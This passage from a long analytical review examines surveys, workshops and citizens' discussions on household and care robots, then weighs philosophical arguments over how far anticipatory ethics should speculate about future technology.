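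Details of the materials affected some answers. The special-purpose cooking robot held a sharp utensil, and one participant called it "a little scary with silver ware". Radka and colleagues thought this might have made the humanoid look better by comparison. They also told participants to assume every robot was "extensively tested" and "approved by the FDA", the US regulator of medical devices, and several gave this as their reason for trusting the humanoid. The ratings therefore apply to a robot already shown to be safe, which is not yet true of the robots on sale.

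### Polls by companies

Hexagon, a Swedish maker of measurement technology, paid for the largest recent poll. The research firm Vitreous World questioned 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries in October and November 2025. According to Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026), 68% of adults would prefer a robot to a human for lifting and moving heavy items. To care for sick people, elderly people or children, 12% would choose a robot and 71% a human. Adults were more comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses (63%) than in hospitals (45%).

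Hexagon's technology chief concluded that the path to adoption "runs through industry". The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it had launched its own humanoid, AEON, for industrial work (Hexagon, 2025). The figures may still be accurate, but Hexagon chose the questions and which results to publish. It also included caregiving in a list of workplace tasks, so respondents may have pictured a robot replacing a nurse on a ward rather than one helping them out of bed at home.

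Another 2026 poll had a similar result. *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a US survey by the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy and the polling company YouGov, and names no other sponsor. Most respondents said they would be comfortable with robots in a grocery store's stock room or loading dock, but only 39% said the same about robots at the self-checkout. The article does not give the sample size or the wording of the questions, so the result is hard to assess.

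YouGov also asked Americans about household robots in a 2025 survey run through its own self-serve service. *Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot* reports that 38% were interested, 93% wanted help with cleaning floors, and 55% wanted help with caring for children or elderly people. The two higher figures presumably come from people who already wanted a robot, since 93% of the public can't want robotic help with floors if only 38% want a household robot. The difference between YouGov's 55% and Hexagon's 12% doesn't show that opinion collapsed within a year, because the two companies asked different groups different questions.

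### How wording changes the answer

In Hexagon's announcement, the technology ethicist Blay Whitby said that most people say no if you ask whether they want a robot to care for them, but yes if you ask whether technology should help them stay independent at home for longer. "It's the same technology, just framed differently," he added. His first claim fits the British results in TechRadar's *Ask people if they want to be cared for by a robot*, where 82% of adults wanted human carers and 5% would choose a robot. Hexagon published no question or percentage to support his second.

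Whitby may be right that people would give these two answers, but the answers don't necessarily contradict each other. *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* points out that many studies implicitly compare a human carer in a nursing home with a device in the person's own home. A man may prefer his daughter's care to a robot's but still choose a robot over a nursing home. He would then answer no to Whitby's first question and yes to the second.

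An American survey provides a partial test of Whitby's claim. In May 2017, the Pew Research Center asked people to consider a robot caregiver that would let older adults keep living in their own homes. The robot would do chores, test vital signs, dispense medication, call for help and keep them company. Pew's *Americans' attitudes toward robot caregivers* (2017) found that 41% would be interested in one for themselves or a relative and 59% would not. Most people still said no when told the robot would help older adults live independently, although far more said yes than in Hexagon's poll.

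Researchers get much higher agreement when they ask about a robot's functions one at a time. *UNRAQ* asked 720 people, most of them women and nearly half caregivers, whether they agreed with statements such as "The robot should remind the elderly about medication". On average, about 90% agreed with the statements about practical help. Respondents could agree that a care robot should provide this help without wanting one.

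| Survey | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hexagon, nine countries | Whether a human or a robot should do care work | 12% chose the robot |
| Pew Research Center, United States | A robot caregiver that lets older people stay at home | 41% were interested |
| *UNRAQ* | What a care robot should do to help | About 90% agreed, on average |

The surveys also differ in country, date and sample, so wording does not account for the whole gap. An experiment can isolate the effect of wording. For *Message Framing and Intention to Use Wearable Robots Among Older Adults* (2024), Cheng and Lou randomly assigned 176 people in Hong Kong, aged 50 to 74, to read different health messages about wearable robots. Messages about what people would gain made them more willing to use the robots than messages about what they would lose.

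Wording also matters for remote operation. Pew asked how people would feel about the robot caregiver if a human operator could watch over the home through its camera around the clock. This would make 48% feel better about the robot and 20% feel worse. However, one of the Washington participants objected to an outsider being able to control the robot, because of "too many privacy issues". Pew had presented the operator as a safeguard for a frail person, so a company could not fairly cite the 48% as support for letting its staff look around a healthy customer's kitchen to finish the washing-up.

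### Answers from people with no prior view

Some people who answer a survey have no opinion until the interviewer asks for one. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. Philip Converse developed the idea in the 1960s from interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same political questions several times over four years. Many people changed their answers back and forth as if they were choosing at random.

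Pew's survey shows how easily this could happen with robots. Pew first asked how much people had heard, read or thought about robot caregivers, and 65% answered "nothing at all". It then asked whether they would be interested in one, and offered only "yes" and "no". Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2017) shows that 2,039 of the 2,045 people asked chose one of the two. Pew did offer "I'm not sure" when it asked whether people had ever lost a job to a machine, and 4% chose it.

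People answer "don't know" more often when the subject is unfamiliar. In a US poll by Brookings, a research institute, 23% were unsure whether they felt comfortable with robots, and 39% were unsure whether the government should set up a federal robotics commission. SIENNA's interviewers accepted "don't know" but didn't offer it. Hamlyn and colleagues acknowledged that more people might have chosen it if interviewers had offered it.

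Pew's respondents did not necessarily answer at random. Pew asked them to explain their answers, and 54% of those who said no mentioned human touch or compassion. Many people have cared for a parent or received care, and they could apply that experience to a machine they had just heard about. Their views about care may be quite stable even if their views about the robot are not. Pew could have checked by asking the same people again a few months later, as Converse's interviewers did. Without a second round, the 59% is a first reaction that could change once people see a real robot or hear other people's reasons in a discussion.

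### Does exposure make people accept robots?

Hexagon's *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026) argues that people worry less where they see robots more often. In Britain, 30% of adults have seen or used a robot in real life, and 52% worry that something might go wrong with one. In China, the figures are 75% and 44%. The two countries differ more on robots in the home. Workplace Insight's *The British seem more worried about robots than anybody else* reports that 32% of British adults would be comfortable with a robot at home, and Hexagon gives 63% for China.

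The pattern is weaker when other countries are included. In Germany, 38% of people have seen or used a robot, about half the share in China, but 44% worry in both countries. In SIENNA's survey, similar shares of Germans (68%) and South Koreans (66%) had heard or read at least a fair amount about robots, but South Koreans were about twice as likely to accept human-like ones.

Even a perfect correlation between exposure and acceptance would not show which came first. Companies have good reason to sell robots where people already like them, so acceptance may lead to exposure. The same problem arises within a country. In Pew's survey, 70% of people who had heard a lot about robot caregivers wanted one, compared with 35% of those who had heard nothing. But people who like the idea are also more likely to read about it. Those who had heard a lot also made up only 6% of the sample, or roughly 120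 people.

A country's exposure to robots and its acceptance of them might also both depend on a third factor, such as national income, women's employment or spending on elderly care, all of which the Oxford study took into account. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier studies, concludes that acceptance depends as much on social and cultural factors as on what robots can do. Some of the difference may also come from how people define "robot", since 76% of Chinese adults and 56% of British adults told Hexagon that they count AI chatbots as robots.

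Researchers could test the effect of exposure by giving robots to randomly chosen households and comparing their views with those of households that received none. The results would depend on the type of robot. Michael Szollosy, a robotics researcher quoted by Hexagon, said that fear often disappears when people meet a robot, "especially a small, friendly one". A humanoid as strong as NEO might not have that effect.

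### The Open Roboethics polls

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that studies the design and regulation of robots, made an early attempt to involve the public in these questions by running polls on the news site Robohub and inviting readers to suggest topics. Robohub's *Poll shows bots seen more as appliance than companion* (2014) reports the results of a poll about home robots. Readers could choose several reasons for buying a robot. Three quarters chose help with chores, while 19% chose a companion for their family and 17% a companion for themselves. More than half (55%) expected home robots of the next five years to be more like tools or appliances than companions.

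A designer could use this result, since companies were then advertising home robots as companions and these readers mostly wanted the housework done. But the readers had chosen to visit a robotics website and then to vote. The initiative itself suggested that Robohub's readership might explain why 43% of respondents said they would buy a robot "just to check it out, as an early adopter". The Moral Machine, a later online experiment about self-driving cars, attracted millions of volunteers, but a larger sample does not remove this bias if the same sort of people keep volunteering.

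SIENNA's sample was partly self-selected too, since most people Kantar tried to reach never completed an interview. But Kantar started from random telephone numbers and could compare its respondents with census-type figures for each country. The Robohub polls are better treated as suggestions from interested readers, who may think of design problems that a random sample would miss. The poll percentages can't be generalized to other people.

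### Reasons, and life with the robot

A well-designed survey can show how common a reaction is, and whether it is more common among men, older people or the French, but it is much less informative about the reasons for it. Of the people who told Pew they did not want a robot caregiver, 12% feared that it would make mistakes and 6% thought that caring was a job for the family. A more reliable robot might satisfy the first group, but no improvement would satisfy the second. A count of yes and no answers combines the two groups. Even Pew's open question left people's reasons largely unexplored, because nobody asked a follow-up, such as whether a daughter would accept the robot if it did the laundry while she sat with her father.

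Surveys are also poor at predicting how people will feel after months with a robot. *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots* notes that the vast majority of studies of robot acceptance have relied on a photograph or video. It also cites earlier work by the same team, in which residents of care institutions rated a robot highly at first and even more highly after interacting with it. That is better evidence about the effect of exposure than a comparison of Britain with China, but a good first meeting may not predict what someone will think after six months of daily annoyances, such as the robot blocking the hallway.

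Radka and colleagues acknowledged that a picture cannot reproduce the feeling of having a six-foot metal object in the room. They also asked a panel of six people with disabilities whether they would want a humanoid to help with everyday tasks, and all six said no. The panellists already used assistive robots at home, whereas most survey participants had little or no experience with robots and found humanoids broadly acceptable. Six people can't represent disabled people in general, but these six knew from experience what it is like to depend on a machine. Companies that take orders for home robots could gather such evidence from more people by surveying buyers before delivery and again six months later, including those who returned the robot.

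## What do workshops and citizens' discussions add?

In a workshop, a researcher can ask why somebody objects to a robot, and participants can raise problems that a questionnaire leaves out. They can also hear one another's reasons and change their minds. However, the discussions described below involved only between about 20 and 742 people, while Kantar interviewed at least 11,000 for SIENNA's telephone survey. None of the discussions' organisers drew a random sample of the public.

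Organisers also want different things from participants. Some collect individual reactions in less than an hour. Others aim for deliberation, in which people receive information and hear each other's reasons before giving a view. These organisers then ask the group for joint recommendations.

### Twenty-two people and a wellbeing robot

In *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) studied social robots that coach people in wellbeing, for instance by leading an exercise from positive psychology. They called their work anticipatory, citing Brey, because few people have met such a robot outside a laboratory. They hoped developers would take account of people who seldom have a say in robotics.

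The researchers recruited 22 people at three events at the University of Cambridge. Six were visitors to a science festival, who each did a short exercise with a robot. They could choose QTrobot, a child-like figure 90 centimetres tall, or Misty II, a toy-like machine on treads, 36 centimetres tall. Each visitor then filled in a worksheet and talked to a researcher for about ten minutes. Twelve others were at a conference for women in computer science, and the remaining four were academics interested in the history and philosophy of science. These two groups watched a video of someone doing a similar exercise with QTrobot, filled in the worksheet and had a group discussion lasting about 40 minutes.

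The worksheet was the Social Robot Co-Design Canvas on Ethics, which Axelsson had helped to develop a few years earlier. A co-design canvas has prompts under which participants write their ideas or worries about a design. This one covers six issues: physical safety, data security, transparency, equality across users, emotional consideration, and behaviour enforcement (roughly, the habits a robot may reinforce in its users). Participants filled in their canvases individually before the discussion, so the researchers could read a shy person's worries even if that person said nothing aloud.

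The researchers did not record the interviews or discussions because they wanted to protect people's privacy and let them talk without feeling observed. Two of them took notes instead, so nobody can check a remark from the discussions against a transcript. The researchers then carried out a thematic analysis, a standard way of sorting written answers. In this method, analysts read everything several times, label passages with short codes, group the codes into themes, and check the themes against the answers.

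### The four questions

Axelsson and colleagues worded their four themes as questions that developers should be able to answer: Is the robot safe and how can we know that? Who is the robot built for and with? Who owns the robot and the data? Why a robot?

On safety, participants worried more about emotional harm than about injury. A festival visitor wrote that a user's affection "won't be returned". One of the academics thought it would be strange to have to reintroduce yourself to a robot that had supported you. Others worried that a young child might become attached to a robot in place of a parent. A single survey question about whether the robot seemed safe would not have separated these worries from the fear of being hit by its arm.

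The second question came from remarks about culture, disability and money. One visitor asked why robots are always white. A participant at the computing conference warned that a coach might "only talk about yoga and green juice", which would not suit everyone, and added that its price would affect who it helped.

In the discussion about ownership, the four academics said they would not use a wellbeing robot if their employer had access to the data. They expected to feel watched, and feared that an employer might demand that staff use the robot to reach a "gold standard" of wellbeing, so that people would have to "perform a type of wellness" for it. Someone described the robot as a possible "silencing strategy", presumably because a manager could answer complaints about overwork by offering another coaching session. The group thought it might be different if a healthcare provider owned the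 robot.

An engineer can't remove this worry by improving the robot, because the same robot with the same software would be acceptable from one owner but not from another. Other people may well draw the same distinction. In the Chiba University survey, people were much more willing to share a home-care robot's data with health professionals than with robotics companies, though the researchers did not report asking about employers.

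Some participants doubted that a robot was needed at all. One academic worried that once a robot exists, people assume they should use it. The academics were the most critical of the three groups.

The festival visitors, who had met a robot, said a lot about its body. One chose Misty for its "really cute face". Another chose it because QTrobot seemed masculine and "looked down on me", while a third preferred QTrobot because he or she could sit and chat with it like a therapist. A visitor also found a robot's lack of eye contact disturbing. Any of several differences could explain why the visitors focused on the machine and the other groups on the institutions around it. The visitors met a live robot while the others watched a video, the groups differed in occupation, and the visitors talked to a researcher one at a time while the others talked among themselves.

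Participants also criticised the canvas. One person at the computing conference noted that it did not cover the use of robots in offices, and one of the academics asked for "larger context considerations". Axelsson and colleagues accepted that the canvas had no direct prompts about a robot's place in an organisation and that its contents had influenced the discussion. In their analysis, they went beyond the six issues, which is how ownership became one of the four questions.

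A worksheet can therefore bias people's answers much as the wording of a survey can. But these participants could say what was missing, and the researchers could act on it. Someone answering Pew's yes-or-no question about robot caregivers has less opportunity to say that their answer depends on who owns the robot.

### What 22 people can and cannot tell us

A simple calculation shows what a group of this size is good for. Suppose that 10% of a population has a particular worry about wellbeing robots, and that researchers choose 22 people from it at random. The chance that any one of them does not have the worry is 0.9, so the chance that none of them has it is 0.9²², or about 0.10. The chance that at least one person in the room has the worry is therefore:

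1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

So the researchers would have about a 90% chance of including somebody with the worry, although that person would still have to mention it. The chance falls to 68% for a worry that 5% of people have, and to 20% for one that 1% have.

The same 22 people would be of little use for measuring how common a view is. Suppose 11 of them said they would use the robot. The usual 95% margin of error is:

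1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 22) ≈ 0.21

The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 71%, so a company could not tell whether most people want its product. A random sample of 1,000 would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

The 22 people in Cambridge were not a random sample, so the 90% figure does not apply to them. They had chosen to attend a science festival, a computing conference or an academic group, and a worry common in care homes or warehouses might be absent from all three. People in a discussion also influence one another, so if four academics agree about employers, it may be because one made a good argument and the others accepted it.

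Axelsson and colleagues considered their sample large enough because they had observed saturation, the point at which further answers stop producing new themes. That may be true for people like these discussing this robot, but cleaners or nurses might have raised other themes. The most detailed worry about employers came from the smallest group, and the researchers might have missed it if they had skipped that event.

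Comparisons between the groups need some care too. In the main text, the researchers attribute a remark about robots treating every user as white and Western to one of the academics, but in the appendix they attribute it to someone at the computing conference.

The list of worries is still useful. A developer can judge whether employers would misuse a wellbeing robot by thinking about how offices work, without knowing whether 5% or 50% of people have thought of that risk. The percentage matters if the developer wants to predict how many workers would refuse to use the robot.

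### SIENNA's workshops in five countries

SIENNA commissioned much larger workshops to go with its telephone survey. Kantar Public's *Qualitative research exploring public attitudes to AI and robotics* (2019) reports that 253 people met in Paris, Hamburg, Warsaw, Athens and Madrid on Saturdays in April 2019. Recruiters filled quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, education and work. They also included at least ten people in each city whom new technology might disadvantage, such as people with disabilities, people over 70 and some immigrants. Participants received 100 to 200 euros, or 300 zlotys in Warsaw.

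The workshop day lasted eight and a half hours, but little of it was about robots. Participants spent two hours each on genomics, human enhancement, and AI with robotics. The AI and robotics session included about 35 minutes on robots in general. The groups in Hamburg and Athens then spent another 35 minutes on robots and jobs, while groups in the other cities discussed drones or self-driving cars. Participants sat in groups of ten or eleven with a moderator and read and discussed handouts. Three or four people with some expertise in law, ethics or the technologies attended each workshop to answer questions.

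Participants in all five cities accepted robots that did dull or dangerous work, such as defusing bombs. Someone in Paris thought a robot could make the beds in a care home so that nurses would have more time for the residents. Participants were less accepting of robots that were supposed to have feelings or provide affection, and least accepting of humanoids, which they found unnerving and unnecessary. They feared that humanoids would confuse children, and they wanted to be able to tell at once that they were dealing with a machine. "I prefer a big robot, a square machine," said a participant in Madrid. People objected less to robot pets, and some would allow one for a person with dementia who could not look after a real animal.

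These discussions help explain why so few people in SIENNA's survey accepted human-like robots. People in the workshops objected to both human looks and human behaviour. They thought a human appearance might deceive or confuse, and that a robot acting as a carer or companion would replace human contact. A company could address the first objection by changing the robot's face, but to address the second it would have to change what it sells the robot to do.

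The findings are mixed for 1X's NEO, which does the sort of housework participants were happy to hand over but has the humanoid shape they disliked. Thirty-five minutes was probably too short for people to consider such a combination.

Participants also set conditions, and the most widely shared was that a human must have the final say over anything a robot decides. They wanted rules to confine robots to certain sectors, such as factories and housework, and keep them out of work that depends on emotional connection, such as nursing. Participants in Athens wanted to bar robots from positions of authority. To deal with lost jobs, people suggested a tax on companies that use robots, quotas for human workers, retraining, and compensation until a worker finds a new job. One participant in France thought a company whose robot replaces six workers should pay compensation for all six.

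Kantar Public was frank about the weaknesses of the exercise. The team had first planned deliberative research, but it lacked the time and money to bring people back for a second meeting or give them long to think. Nobody transcribed the recordings. Note-takers summarised the discussions, moderators summarised the notes for each country, and Kantar staff in Britain wrote the report from those summaries.

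## Is anticipatory ethics too speculative to guide anyone?

In SIENNA's workshops, people proposed taxes and compensation for job losses that robots had not yet caused. They may have been preparing sensibly, or they may have been planning for a future that will never arrive. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thinks ethicists have too often wasted their time on such futures. He criticized the ethics of nanotechnology, especially the idea that nanotechnology would give people new senses, minds linked to machines, or endless life. But one of his examples concerns intelligent machines, and his critics and supporters have since applied his argument to other technologies.

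### How an "if" turns into a "then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) described a proposal that he attributed to the futurologist Ian Pearson and many others. According to this proposal, if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, we need to change our criminal codes to hold machines responsible. The proposal moves from something that might happen to a task for lawmakers, and anyone who starts to argue about how to punish such machines has already accepted that they will exist.

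Nordmann called this "foreshortening the conditional". He accepted the full conditional, that if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. He objected to the next step, which treats anyone who doubts that the research will succeed as already an accomplice to murder.

Writers make this move in several ways. Some extend a trend. Others describe a new technology as a continuation of older ones, as the bioethicist Arthur Caplan did when he called farming, plumbing and clothes attempts to transcend human nature. Nordmann replied that plumbing makes the world easier to live in without changing people's bodies. Still others shift the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence rests on a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the alternative.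 Nordmann objected that "nobody can rule it out" had become a reason to debate the consequences.

His second argument is that ethicists have limited attention. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) complained that ethicists were discussing brain implants that could read thoughts while mostly overlooking deep-brain stimulation, which uses electrodes to stimulate the brain. Doctors were already using it to help people with Parkinson's disease, and it could also alter moods and even personalities. Nordmann and Rip added that philosophers who discuss a technology's distant future make its promoters' promises more believable.

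The third argument is that people cannot coherently judge some imagined futures. To say whether an "enhanced" humanity would be better, someone would need a standpoint outside humanity as it is. Nordmann asked whether the world would improve if many more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and whether they would start fighting one another. He thought people could make sense of improving a single trait, such as strength or speed, but only by treating a human being as a machine with adjustable parts.

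This last argument is weak when applied to most robots. A family deciding whether to let a machine fold the laundry doesn't have to imagine being another kind of creature. The argument is stronger for scenarios of technomoral change, such as one in which people raised by robots no longer see why anyone would want a human carer.

### The debates Nordmann exempts

Nordmann accepted some discussions of the future. He had no objection to debate about effects that doctors can already produce, such as those of Viagra or cosmetic surgery. He also accepted thought experiments, in which philosophers use an impossible case to examine their values without believing it will happen. He approved of the response to global warming because people first checked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it.

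He also thought ethicists could criticise a vision of the future if somebody was already funding research based on it. They could ask why anyone should accept a particular promise now, without having to decide how likely the vision was to come true.

Much of the ethics of household robots passes this test. Companies are already spending money on robots meant to work without a remote operator, and they need recordings from real homes to train them. An ethicist can ask what a company records and whether visitors know about it without predicting that the robots will ever work alone. A debate about whether it is wrong to switch off a robot that suffers fails the test unless everyone involved treats it as a thought experiment.

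### Roache on unlikely cases

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that some possible futures would be very good or very bad, and that people can't steer towards the good ones until somebody has identified them. She argued that if ethicists waited for each technology to arrive, scientists would develop it without moral guidance. She thought ethicists should concentrate on what is most valuable, whether or not it is current or likely.

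One of her examples was a child trapped in a cave. Most people would want to send a rescue team even if it would probably find the child dead. In *Speculative Ethics*, King, Whitaker and Jones answered by adding children in other caves. If there are too few rescuers to search every cave at once, they should start where a child is most likely to be alive. An ethicist choosing what to study has the same problem.

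Roache also mentioned bacteria that may one day resist every antibiotic. King and colleagues replied that resistant bacteria were already killing patients, so research on the present problem also prepared for the future one. Work on the present problems of robots often does the same. A rule about who may see a home robot's video protects people from today's remote operators, and it would still be useful if software replaced the operators and the company kept the recordings.

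King and colleagues conceded that an ethicist who studied only current and imminent problems would miss some serious harms. This put them close to Roache, who had accepted that some possibilities are too unlikely to be worth the time. Both would weigh what is at stake in a possibility against how likely it is, but King and colleagues would normally start with present problems.

They disagreed more sharply about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Roache noted that some people had sued to stop it because of an extremely small chance that it would destroy the earth. King and colleagues answered that the same reasoning would rule out all chemistry, since some new compound might conceivably destroy the ozone layer.

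In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Sven Ove Hansson, who helped to devise ethical technology assessment, called this kind of reasoning a "mere possibility argument". It holds that nobody should take an action because it could lead to something terrible. Sometimes that is reason enough. If a visitor to a weapons factory puts a newly made pistol to his head as a joke, someone should stop him because it may be loaded. But people can invent such arguments against almost any action, and often against its opposite. For example, someone could oppose care robots because they might leave their owners lonely, or oppose a ban on them because it might leave a person lying on the floor after a fall. To choose between the two, someone has to estimate how likely each outcome is and what it would take to prevent it.

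### What a 24% chance justifies

Suppose a forecaster tells the following story about the next ten years. Software replaces the remote operators of home robots. Prices then fall far enough for home-care agencies to buy the robots. The agencies cut their carers' visits, and many clients go for days without seeing another person. Suppose also that each of these four steps has a 70% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is:

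0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

Each step in the story is more likely than not, but the whole story will probably turn out false. Readers easily miss this because extra details make a story more vivid while making it less probable.

The 24% is the chance of this particular sequence of events, but the clients could also lose their visitors in other ways, such as an agency running out of money or failing to recruit carers. If two other independent causes each also had a 24% chance of producing the same result, the chance of at least one of the three happening would be 1 − 0.76³, or about 56%. A forecaster who is wrong about the robots could therefore still be right that the clients will be lonely.

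Suppose the local authority values the harm in the robot story at $2 million and is considering two precautions. It could require agencies to report how often each client sees a human, so that officials can step in early. This would cost $20,000 and prevent half the harm. Or it could ban care robots for ten years, which would prevent all the harm but cost $600,000, mostly in help that clients would go without. On a simple calculation, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm.

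| Chance of each step | Chance of the whole story | Expected benefit of reporting (cost $20,000) | Expected benefit of the ban (cost $600,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | $130,000 | $260,000 |
| 70% | 24% | $240,000 | $480,000 |
| 80% | 41% | $410,000 | $820,000 |

The reporting rule would be worth adopting even if the story had only a 3% chance of coming true, but the ban needs a chance above 30%. An estimate of 24% therefore supports only the reporting rule, though a small error in the estimate for each step is enough to reverse the verdict on the ban. People who disagree about the future of robots could still agree to the reporting rule, while justifying the ban would require a more accurate forecast than anyone is likely to have.

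The dollar figures are invented, and some people would reject the whole calculation because they think old people have a right to human company that no saving can outweigh. A precaution with small drawbacks can also become harmful if nobody removes it. Hansson's example is the lifetime ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men, which many countries introduced in the early 1980s to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but many countries still had one in 2020, which made donors scarcer and may have encouraged prejudice. The local authority could reduce this risk by giving its reporting rule an expiry date.

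### How good have the forecasts been?

The 70% in the example was invented too. Brey expected existing forecasts and expert panels to supply better estimates, though he acknowledged that even a careful study would miss many products and might predict some that never appear.

But he supported his method with arguments and illustrations, and didn't show how often forecasts made this way had come true. Later versions of the method did not fill this gap. ATE Plus requires only plausible scenarios, which can't be scored for accuracy because a plausible scenario that never happens isn't a mistake. Bhalla and colleagues compared frameworks but did not check whether any of the forecasts had been right. Without a record of accuracy, a robot company can't tell whether a warning from an ATE analyst is more reliable than a guess by one of its own engineers.

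Analysts could start a record by writing down dated predictions with probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. A 70% prediction scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. An analyst whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time will average 0.21 on them, slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

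This would be slow, because SIENNA and TechEthos looked as far as twenty years ahead. A warning can also turn out false because people acted on it, as the philosopher Seth Lazar thinks happened to some extent with biased algorithms. The scorer would have to record what developers changed, or a useful warning would be counted as a bad forecast. Few people seem to want to do this scoring. Nordmann and Rip found little incentive and few institutional means to hold anyone to their claims about nanotechnology, and Lazar, who defends anticipatory ethics, has remarked that futurists rarely hold themselves to their past predictions.

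The existing checks are scattered and mostly concern technologies other than robots. In 1999 Francis Collins, who led the US genome institute, imagined a 23-year-old patient in 2010 who would take a set of genetic tests and receive preventive drugs matched to the results. King and colleagues later found that medicine had not reached this level by 2010. They still thought the ethicists' work had been worthwhile, because it helped lawmakers and doctors prepare rules on genetic information. The ethicists had expected the technology too soon, but they had identified real issues, such as whether employers and insurers could use the test results.

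Nordmann's own examples give a mixed result. He mocked the minutes of a workshop whose participants noted that brain implants had gone from transmitting 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and suggested that implants might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. They did not, but in 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned paralysed women's attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, at most about half the speed of conversation. Nordmann had said that no existing trend led to anything like speech. He was right that the machines would not read thoughts, since these implants pick up the brain's signals for moving the mouth and throat, but he underestimated what engineers could do with those signals.

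Nordmann also chose a poor example in Bostrom's remark about human-level AI. General-purpose AI systems now write software and prove new theorems, and people who began thinking about them in 2006 were not wasting their time. But this doesn't make the inference Nordmann objected to valid. In 1969 some people feared that a substance called polywater would turn all the water on earth into more polywater. As far as they knew, this was possible, but chemists soon showed that polywater did not exist.

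Driverless cars are the most instructive comparison for robots. In the Moral Machine experiment, volunteers chose whom a car with failed brakes should spare, such as its passengers or people crossing the road. When robotaxis reached San Francisco, the fire department complained that they were blocking fire engines. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging.

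The car failed to detect that someone was underneath it, and the company then concealed what had happened. Neither problem involved a choice between two lives. An analyst using Brey's checklist would have been more likely to anticipate the concealment than someone studying the brake-failure dilemma, because the checklist includes accountability. The dilemma still has some value, because designers divide risk between people when they decide how much room a car should leave a cyclist.

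This is weak evidence because it compares one famous thought experiment with a few incidents that made the news and leaves out everything else ethicists wrote about driverless cars. An informal look at ETICA's robotics list is no more conclusive. The list included surveillance and telepresence, which are now central worries about NEO. It also included robot rights and machines overtaking humankind, which have little to do with the present problems of NEO's customers. But the list gave no probabilities, and a long enough list will always include some items that turn out to be right.

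### Lazar's technological horizon

Lazar's 2025 defence is meant to work even if nobody can forecast well. Writing about artificial intelligence, he advised ethicists to stop predicting how everything will turn out and instead make conditional claims about particular hazards and opportunities: if a system has a certain feature, and companies release it more or less as it is, then a certain harm becomes more likely. His main example was AI agents, programs that carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. He expected them to concentrate power further because a few large companies dominate the online economy. He presented this as a tendency that people could resist, not as a prediction that the companies would win.

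He also argued that ethicists should consider only futures within the "technological horizon", the boundary of the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from present technology and institutions. Ethicists should study plausible extensions of existing systems, because beyond the horizon they would have to invent both the machine and the society around it, and could not influence a purely hypothetical system. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* similarly proposes that ethicists match their method to the maturity of the technology. Lazar's approach is cautious, like Brey's generic approach, but it allows claims about particular products and settings.

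For a home robot, a claim of this kind might be that if the robot can show live video to someone outside the home, and its buyer lives elsewhere, the buyer can watch a resident who never agreed to be watched. A designer can act on this without knowing how many robots the company will sell. The four-step story about care agencies includes a similar warning, that agencies may use robots to replace visits, but a reader who finds the whole story unlikely might dismiss the warning.

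Using conditional claims still requires some judgement of probability. A company that can afford only one of two safeguards has to ask which condition is more likely to be met. There are also endless conditional claims to choose from, and although the horizon is supposed to exclude the wilder ones, its position is open to dispute. Lazar suspected that AI capable of transforming every part of society lay within it, but accepted that reasonable experts disagreed. Someone more sceptical could use the same definition and leave such AI out.

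Lazar thought that conditional claims could not plausibly add to hype. The claim "if the robot works alone, its owner may be lonely" does not imply that the robot will ever work alone, but people can hear it as a prediction. Nordmann complained that speakers and listeners lose sight of the "if". A newspaper could run the sentence as a warning about lonely robot owners, and a manufacturer could quote it as proof that serious people expect an autonomous robot. An ethicist can make this harder by including evidence about whether the condition will be met, such as the fact that NEO still uses remote operators for complex chores.

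Conditional phrasing doesn't solve the problem of scarce attention, because a conditional claim takes as long to research as a prediction. Lazar answered this objection separately. He said that whether concern for one problem takes attention away from another is a factual question that reasoning alone can't settle, and that future harms may be worse than present ones. He was right to ask for evidence. Nordmann and Rip showed that ethicists had neglected deep-brain stimulation, but not that ethicists would have studied it if they had ignored thought-reading implants.

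However, some resources are fixed. A researcher who spends a year on one subject can't spend it on another, and a grant committee has a limited budget. For this reason, King and colleagues said that moral philosophers should be working on problems such as famine and health inequality. By that standard, very few of them should be writing about household robots, even the ones already on sale. The horizon is a less drastic way to save time, because work on robots that companies are about to sell can also help people who already live with one.

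Lazar thought early work was most needed when a technology was advancing fast, could spread soon after its discovery, and might turn out very well or very badly, and when people had some influence over it. A new AI model can reach millions of people in an update, but home robots spread more slowly because somebody has to build and deliver each one. Ethicists therefore have a little longer to watch the first few thousand homes that have them. They have less time when a company sends new software to robots it has already sold.

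### Robot rights and speculation as a tool

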